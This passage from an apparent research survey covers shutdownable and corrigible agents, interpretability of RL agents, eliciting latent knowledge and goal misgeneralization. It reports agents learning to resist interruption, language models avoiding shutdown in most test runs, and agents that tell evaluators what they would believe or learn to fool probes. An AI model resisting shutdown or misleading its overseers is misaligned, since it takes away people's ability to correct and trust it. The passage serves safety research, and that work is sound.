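Another approach keeps the reward unchanged but changes how the agent learns from interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a person who sometimes overrides the agent's actions, as a supervisor might steer a robot away from a blind corner. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the button that triggers them. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn the policy it would have learned without interruptions.

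Whether it does depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action that actually followed)

Suppose the short route takes the robot past the supervisor. From there, continuing is worth 1.0 and turning back is worth 0.2, and the supervisor makes it turn back half the time. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values the short route at 0.99. Sarsa values it at about 0.59, because it averages in the interruptions. If a detour is worth 0.8, the Sarsa robot learns to take it and avoid the supervisor, while the Q-learning robot still takes the short route.

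Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible as well. The changed update rule uses the action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

The difference also shows up in neural networks. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in a small grid with interruptions. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed the interruptions, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly according to the rewards that follow, learned to resist them. Neither agent had a human prior, so this is direct evidence that the choice of algorithm affects whether experience-trained agents accept interruption.

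However, the protection works only if the interruption counts as a change to the robot's action. If the button cuts the power and ends the run, the robot's data contain a situation followed by no further reward, and Q-learning lowers the value of whatever led there. A robot that plans with a world model might also predict that blocking the button would let it ship more parcels, even if interruptions never affected its learned values. Like an agent with utility indifference, an agent that has learned to ignore interruptions has no reason to repair a broken button.

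### No preference about when a run ends

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives, or trajectories, of the same length. For example, a parcel-shipping robot should prefer shipping ten parcels in an hour to shipping five in an hour, but have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run.

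Having no preference between a longer and a shorter run differs from valuing them equally. If the robot valued them exactly equally, one more parcel in the longer run would make it prefer that run. Soares and colleagues and Thornley have separately proved that, under mild-looking conditions, agents will rarely be so exactly balanced. Thornley avoids the problem by dropping the condition that an agent can rank every pair of options. People sometimes can't do this either. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agents don't form a preference between runs of different lengths, however much one of the runs is improved.

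"Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference if it chooses at random. To train this, engineers run the agent through the same environment many times without letting it remember earlier runs. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is how many earlier runs had the length it has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first four runs were all short. In the fifth run, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 for another short run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a long one. An agent that could remember would alternate. Without memory, the best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible either way. Thornley and colleagues prove that this is optimal.

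The rule was first tested on agents that stored their policies in tables. In a small grid with coins, each run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents trained on coins alone almost always pressed the button. Agents trained with the new rule pressed it about half the time, then collected the most valuable coin within reach. The rule needs only a rough estimate of m. In a separate test without the correction for m, agents still chose fairly randomly between short and long runs when the coin in one was worth anywhere from a tenth to ten times as much as the coin in the other.

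Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In the table, usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length of the run. Neutrality measures, in bits, how random the agent's choice between run lengths is, so choosing between two lengths with equal probability scores 1.

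| | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new rule | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new rule | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The agents trained with the new rule were slightly less useful on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting. A2C is the algorithm that learned to resist interruption in Leike's test, so the result suggests that engineers are not limited to algorithms like Q-learning.

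### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses run lengths at random would not also resist shutdown at random. Real situations are uncertain, so every run length remains possible whether the agent resists or allows shutdown. The agent then has to decide whether to give something up to change the chances of each length. Thornley argues that competent agents will not do this when they have no preference between the outcomes, just as someone happy with any flavour would not bribe an ice cream seller to rig a random draw.

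Thornley's example is a badly misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips:

| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it. This result depends on resistance reducing the number of paperclips, which Thornley expects in almost every situation because resisting takes time and energy that could have gone into making them.

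One exception is accidental resistance, such as building a paperclip factory on top of the stop button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down. Another exception arises if surviving after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful. If the agent would then expect 10 paperclips from a late shutdown, resisting is worse given an early shutdown but better given a late one, and the rule no longer settles the choice. Thornley replies that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would resist only feebly. In one example, this raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

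Researchers have so far used only language models to test whether agents trained to choose at random between short and long options also refuse to pay to delay shutdown. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to choose at random between the best short and long options, then tested them on new problems where they could pay for a delay. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama, a substantial improvement but still well above zero. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying was better for every length. Agents trained from random weights could behave differently because they have no human prior to help them connect the two kinds of problem.

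Thorstad objects that agents are less useful if they are indifferent to how long they run. Even if pressing the delay button let such an agent collect a thousand coins instead of one, the agent would press it only half the time, and the loss has no upper limit. Thornley argues that under uncertainty these agents can still invest for the future. Under a further condition, an agent adds up its results across all possible lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Earning now yields $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of $2 across the two lengths. Investing yields nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a total of $3, so the agent invests. This does not fully answer Thorstad, because some actions are valuable for keeping the agent running. If a crash counts as a shutdown,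 a robot with this indifference has no reason to take a longer route just to avoid crashing.

### Ordered safety objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five separate scores in strict order of priority:

1. Deferring to people
2. Preserving their access to the off switch
3. Telling the truth
4. Having little impact, measured with a version of attainable utility preservation
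5. Doing the task, for a limited reward.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower-weighted scores can make up for a violation on a higher-weighted one. For example, if each score is 1 when the agent complies fully and 0 otherwise, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because the last four add up to only 15. An unlimited reward for parcels would break this, since enough parcels would outweigh the off-switch score.

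This design gives the agent a positive reason to keep the switch within reach, unlike utility indifference. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, where an agent without such priorities may have reason to bypass the human. A second theorem covers many steps, agents that create copies of themselves, and scores the agent has learned imperfectly. If the errors in the scores and in planning are small, the probability of breaking any safety property stays below a known limit.

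For the warehouse robot, the difficult part is learning the scores. Engineers could measure whether people can reach the switch, but they would have to decide what honesty means for a machine with a few warning lights. The weights above also might not prevent small violations. An action that lowers the deference score by only 0.01 reduces the total by 0.16 points, which a good delivery could outweigh, so the gaps between the weights would have to be much larger.

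The guarantees also fail if an attacker modifies the agent. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible (the halting problem). Engineers can still efficiently check whether a modified agent stays safe over a limited number of steps.

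### Asking a language model to stop

Developers can ask a language model in plain words to accept shutdown. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models available in 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

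Developers can also train a model's character on written principles and examples of an assistant that accepts correction. Both approaches use what the model already knows about people. Thorstad compares such an assistant to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to stop when they ask, and the request is also evidence that continuing may do harm.

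The robot could learn to stop when a red light comes on, but it would not know that the light means someone wants it to stop. Engineers also could not easily train it to avoid every form of resistance, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. Thornley points out that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. The length of a run is much simpler, and a clock can measure it.

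### Other goals and successors

The guarantees for all four designs apply to a stated objective, a learning rule or a pattern of choices, and a trained network may not have learned what the proof assumes. If the robot trained with utility indifference rarely encountered the payment, it may have learned only to ship parcels. Nayebi's theorem allows for learning errors, but errors that are small on average in the simulator may be large in a real warehouse.

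Thornley and colleagues reply that indifference to run length should be easier to teach reliably than good values, because engineers can reward it accurately and simple patterns tend to generalise well. They intend this indifference as a backup for agents that have already learned the wrong goal. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether it is easier to teach reliably by comparing how well different properties persist in unfamiliar situations.

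An agent could also get around these designs by building other machines. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that an agent's indifference to length guarantees nothing about any agents it creates. It argues that exact copies would share the property, and that an agent unwilling to give up anything to prevent shutdown would also not give up anything to hide what it was building. Changing a copy so that it resisted shutdown but kept its abilities would probably require a new training process, which would face its own alignment problem.

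This is more reassuring about agents that copy themselves than about agents that train helpers from scratch. In Cullen and colleagues' grids, agents trained with ordinary reward had a neutrality of zero. An agent that trained a helper this way to ship more parcels could therefore unintentionally create one that cares about staying on.

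## Reading the internals of agents never trained on text

A robot trained to have no preference about how long it runs may still have learned to care about staying on, and its behaviour in the simulator may not reveal this. Engineers could look inside the network using methods from interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what a network represents and how it computes its actions. Much of this research concerns language models, but the basic methods need only the numbers inside a network, so they can also be used on an agent that has never processed text.

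### Probes, interventions and dictionaries

Each layer of the warehouse robot's network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. To find out whether a layer represents nearby workers, engineers could record its activations in thousands of simulated scenes and label each scene by whether a worker was within two metres. They would train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that a worker is that close. If the probe is usually right about new scenes, the layer contains this information in a simple form.

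A probe can mislead if it computes the answer itself from information about the scene, so researchers compare it with a probe that receives only the raw input. It can also mislead if it finds information that the network contains but never uses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) says that interpretability research tends to produce false positives, and recommends checking results with interventions, in which engineers change activations while the network runs and watch what happens. For example, they might add the probe's weights to the robot's activations, so that the layer represents a worker who isn't there, and see whether the robot slows down.

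Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of many quantities. The autoencoder learns a larger dictionary of features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Its training minimises

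reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. If this works, one of the robot's features might respond only to shelves and another only to workers.

People choose and label the concepts for a probe and interpret an autoencoder's features. For example, *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores a game-playing agent's features against human-defined concepts, such as which shape the agent selected. Neither method requires the agent to have a human prior or a language interface.

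### Chess concepts, familiar and new

In 2022, Tom McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in different layers of AlphaZero's network at different points in training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports their finding that AlphaZero represented the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops, most clearly in the middle to late layers and very late in training. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it must have formed such concepts because they help to win at chess. By the same logic, the warehouse robot should represent where workers are but not whether they are upset.

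More recent chess networks also contain recognisable concepts. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network design that made Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, more than 100 Elo points stronger. The resulting network learned features for well-known ideas such as forks and pins, and for less familiar patterns.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people do not have. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the activations such that

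v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z is the list of activations for a position. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Each direction is a candidate for the idea that made the chosen plan better.

The researchers kept a candidate only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, which activations from AlphaZero's own games described no better than activations from human games did.

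Four chess grandmasters tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
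| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it. The pawn's new position lets AlphaZero give up its queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, which goes against a basic principle of human chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the new ones afterwards. Another concept involved valuing space over captured material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying this concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle.

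These results suggest that people can learn some of what a self-taught agent discovers, but the evidence is thin. Each grandmaster solved only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. And because Schut and colleagues filtered for concepts that were easy to teach, the experiment gives no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

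### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Engineers who worry that the warehouse robot will leave crates in front of a camera would like to see its plan before it acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and had no separate world model, so it was not obvious that it planned.

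Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can instead be "never", if the agent won't make that move. A probe given only the 32 activations for a square predicted both facts far better than a probe given the agent's raw observation.

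When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent replaced any that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it were planning while it waited.

To check that the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the start of the long one. When they intervened on the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

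In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a similar network's activations directly, without needing probes. They inspected all 96 of its main channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board, and found 59 that marked where boxes or the agent would go. Erasing the memory in these 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing only 37 of the 59, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%.

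Taufeeque and colleagues also found the weights that extend a route by one square. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. Four networks trained from different random weights had similar channels. However, the researchers could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels did.

### Goals in a maze agent

Reading a plan shows what an agent is about to do, but not which goal it will pursue in a new situation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for goals in an agent known to misgeneralise its goal. During training, the agent earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances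 within the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the agent's last choice of route, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often steer the agent toward a part of the maze by raising the one activation, out of 32,768, that corresponded to it.

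This control was only partial. The agent sometimes ignored the edit and was hard to steer to some places, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they did not find.

They also found only the intended goal. For safety, finding what drew the agent to the corner would have mattered more. That may be just a habit of moving up and right, with no channel that tracks a destination. Likewise, if the warehouse robot had learned to carry parcels to green lamps, engineers might find a channel for loading doors and wrongly conclude that it had learned the intended goal.

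### Agents with world models

If an agent plans with a world model, researchers can also examine that model, which has to represent what might happen. Byrnes's proposal for making concern for people rewarding in itself requires a small network to recognise a predicted injury inside a robot's world model.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained probes on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to simulate Atari games. The probes were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In Breakout, they scored 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND on the ball's horizontal position, and just under 0.6 on its vertical position. They did better in Pong, at 0.97 and 0.98. The probes also read the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so that result shows little about the models. Pushing IRIS's activations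 further along a probe's direction changed the model's predictions more. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses the information, but the test measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

Editing a world model is harder than reading it, because each prediction feeds into the next. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction made at one step still improved predictions over the next eight. They replaced the model's activations with those the real scene would have produced. For the model STORM in the game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit.

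This ideal correction gave a lasting benefit in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. But it requires knowing the real scene, which engineers do not know when the robot is predicting the future, so Yao and colleagues tried ten methods that learn a correction from training examples. The best method beat the ideal correction in only one combination, and most had small or inconsistent effects. An engineer could therefore fix what the robot predicts now and still have little effect on the plan it is evaluating.

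A world model can also achieve strong control without faithfully capturing how its environment works, as Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) note in *world2vec*. Their alternative learns from observations and actions without reward, and reproduces the true behaviour of simulated systems over long periods with far fewer parameters. If it extends to complicated environments, engineers might get world models that are easier to check, but a warehouse with people in it is much less regular than the systems tested so far.

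### Varied environments and readable features

Some networks are easier to read than others, perhaps partly because their training was more varied. In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws, but only in agents that had trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level.

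Their explanation is that an agent trained on a few levels can memorise them. One trained on 100 levels seemed to have learned how many steps were left until the end, using irrelevant objects in the background. An agent that meets new levels all the time does better if it recognises the objects themselves. To test this, the researchers trained two agents for each number of levels, and two of them judged how many of each agent's features made sense. These are the averages:

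| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They called their hypothesis "highly unproven".

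Later evidence on the hypothesis is indirect. The Sokoban and maze agents trained on many generated levels, and both had readable channels, which fits the hypothesis. But Zhang's probes also worked on world models trained on Breakout and Pong, which have no randomly generated levels. This result may not contradict the hypothesis, because those models learned to predict images instead of choosing actions, and a probe can find a concept that no single feature represents. A better test would repeat the CoinRun experiment on several kinds of agent, using judges who don't know how each agent was trained.

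If the hypothesis is right, engineers could make the robot more readable without any human data, by varying what they want to be able to read. Random positions for workers and crates might give it separate features for each. But if every simulated worker wore an orange vest, it might have a feature only for orange. Variety is also not enough if the thing that varies has no bearing on the reward. (Varied training may also help to fix which goal the agent learns, which is a separate benefit.)

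### What goes missing without language

A sparse autoencoder can produce far more features than people have time to examine, so researchers who study language models often have another language model label them. The labelling model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. A vision-language model could label the warehouse robot's features from camera frames in the same way, but it might describe what the frames show instead of what matters to the robot.

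*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested how well eight language models explained why a chess engine preferred one move to another. Their explanations often relied on surface details of the position instead of ideas that carry over to other positions. Language models may have even more trouble explaining the choices of a warehouse robot, because people have written a great deal about chess and almost nothing about what a robot might notice in one particular warehouse.

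Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels automatically, without a language model, by measuring how well each one predicted later movements of the agent or a box. This is a good method for an agent without language, but someone must first list the events a channel might predict.

Words also make a language model's internals easier to study. Researchers can ask the model to be honest and then to lie, and compare its activations. Some robots allow a limited version of this. The policies in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* take an instruction in words, so some of their activations correspond to particular words. The warehouse robot has no such activations, so to find a direction in its activations that represents danger, engineers would have to stage dangerous scenes and safe ones that are otherwise alike.

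Some failures have causes other than missing language. One way to study a network that classifies photographs is to generate an image that strongly activates one neuron, which often gives a recognisable picture. On the CoinRun agent, the same technique produced only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers think this is because the game can be solved by spotting small patterns of pixels, so the agent never had to learn what objects generally look like.

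The hardest features to label are those that match no human concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person understands such a concept by asking them to predict whether it applies to new examples. Schut and colleagues used puzzles as this kind of test, but their students had spent their lives on chess. An overseer would have to learn many of the robot's concepts and keep up as it formed new ones.

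### Asking an agent what it knows

It would be easier if the agent could report what it knows. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting it to do so "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" refers to facts that the questioners cannot observe. For example, engineers might give the robot a light and reward it for switching the light on when a worker is nearby. The robot might hear the footsteps of a worker behind a stack of crates, while the supervisors who check its answers see only the camera image.

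In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about this kind of training. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer the evaluator would believe.

Their first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the supervisors check 1,000 answers and wrongly mark "nobody there" as correct in 30 cases because crates hide a worker. An honest robot earns 970 points and an evaluation simulator earns 1,000. Any agent capable enough to find the best policy will therefore be an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes might not have this effect, because the robot could not anticipate them.

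If the engineers remove those 30 cases, every remaining mark is correct, and both kinds of robot earn 970 points out of 970. The second theorem shows that training may produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data and the training method does not favor one equally successful agent over another. This is the green lamp problem again, with "what the supervisor would say" in place of the lamp.

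The result is less sweeping than the paper's title, and how far it applies to the robot depends on its assumptions:

- Training does not favour one successful agent over another. Real training usually does have preferences, and the theorem gives no probability that it will produce the wrong agent. A language model starts out with many examples of people reporting what they believe, which may favour honesty. The robot has no such examples, but it already represents workers and would have to learn from scratch how supervisors judge. That might also favour honesty, at least early in training.
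- Feedback depends only on behaviour. Engineers who can read the robot's activations could break the tie by rejecting any version whose light disagrees with a probe for workers. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. If the engineers trained the robot to satisfy the probe, however, it might learn to fool the probe.
- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and share a language for asking about them. This makes the theorems more striking, since honesty isn't guaranteed even under such favourable conditions. But it leaves out what may be the robot's main difficulty. If nothing in its world model corresponds to a worker being in pain, it is unclear what an honest answer about pain would be.

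The first theorem also assumes a single answer that does not affect anything else the reward depends on, so it does not cover a robot whose light causes supervisors to clear the aisle. The second theorem does not need this condition.

### From small agents to large ones

Researchers have found familiar concepts inside AlphaZero and Leela, which play far better than any person, so high ability alone doesn't make a network unreadable. They have also started looking for plans in larger networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that predicts a language model's whole route through a grid from three sets of activations. The decoder predicts all the moves at once, so it cannot build a plan from its own earlier guesses.

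The most complete results, though, come from unusually convenient cases. Each layer of the Sokoban network has the same grid as the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They could also guess in advance what a plan would be made of. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in another small game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Nobody has a similar account of what makes up the plans of a robot that works among people for months.

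Ruling out a hidden goal is also harder than finding a known one. Engineers would have to account for everything in the network that affects its choices, and even the small agents contained mechanisms that researchers missed. In *Understanding RL Vision*, for instance, the researchers edited the CoinRun agent's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. Its failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, but when they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, the rate was 32.2%. The edited agent evidently had other ways of detecting them.

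Finding a mechanism doesn't tell us for certain how an agent will behave, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in the chess network Leela. Even if a probe showed that the robot had worked out a safe route, the robot might still take another one because its learned priors favored it.

On present evidence, engineers could probably check a large agent for a specific plan or fact that they can describe and stage in a simulator. Even in maze-solving agents, researchers have not managed to find a goal that nobody suspected, or to show that no such goal exists. If an agent keeps learning, the meaning of its activations may change, so engineers would have to retest their probes periodically on newly labelled scenes.

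## Choosing training environments so that the intended goal is learned

Engineers cannot yet search a trained network for a goal that nobody suspects, so it would be better if the agent never learned one. The warehouse robot would have lost points during training for going to lamps if some simulated loading doors had had no green lamp and some lamps had hung elsewhere. Engineers can arrange this without human demonstrations, human judgements or a shared language. The method also suits experience-trained agents because most of them learn in simulators that engineers control.

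### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the best-known demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game CoinRun. They rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training levels had varied a great deal in other ways, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles but didn't help it distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right".

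The reward was accurate and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels, so this was not specification gaming. The researchers found the same problem in the cheese maze, where the mouse agent headed for the usual corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line, but its training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

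An agent can also learn to treat a useful step towards a goal as a goal in itself. In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

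Different parts of an agent can learn different wrong goals. The CoinRun agent's value function gave its highest values next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it. Engineers therefore cannot rely on an agent's value function to identify the goal its policy has learned.

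Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. The cheese maze required more variation, as the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) tested another remedy, in which the agent kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving reward information there. This agent also learned to go for the coin.

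### Levels that separate two goals

In these experiments, the researchers knew which wrong goal to expect. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask how training could expose a proxy, meaning a goal that usually coincides with the intended one, without anyone naming it first. They divide levels (the situations in which an agent trains) into two kinds:

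- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A building with the lamp above the loading door is an example.
- In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount C. A building with the lamp above the emergency exit is an example.

The risk is greatest when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment. If α is their share in training and β their share in deployment, the worst case is α near 0 and β near 1.

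Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels:

max over π of [average over levels θ of V(π, θ)]

where V(π, θ) is the return of policy π in level θ. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so the researchers assume that it stops somewhere within ε of the best average. Their first theorem covers returns scaled to run from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that training might stop at pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best possible return there.

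Suppose the lamp hangs in the wrong place in one simulated building in a thousand. A robot that always goes to the lamp loses at most 1 point in each of those buildings, so its average return is at most 0.001 below the best. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop with this robot. If 90% of real buildings have a lamp in the wrong place and the robot loses a full point in each, it then loses 0.9 points on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

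Minimax regret replaces the average with a worst case. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Training then looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

min over π of [max over θ of G(π, θ)]

In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. The lamp-seeking robot has a regret of 1 in a building with the lamp above the emergency exit. The adversary keeps choosing such buildings until the robot goes to the door.

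According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. An agent that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. With ε = 0.01, the robot therefore loses at most 0.01, even if every real lamp is in the wrong place. The bound is looser for an agent that cannot see everything. For example, if two buildings look identical from the charging dock but have doors at opposite ends, no single policy is best in both.

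An adversary that looked only for low returns would not work, because it would choose impossible levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in a cheese maze. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels such an adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary randomly generated levels. The agents trained with it did not learn to handle even ordinary mazes. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because no policy can do better in an impossible level, so regret there is zero.

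### Results in three small mazes

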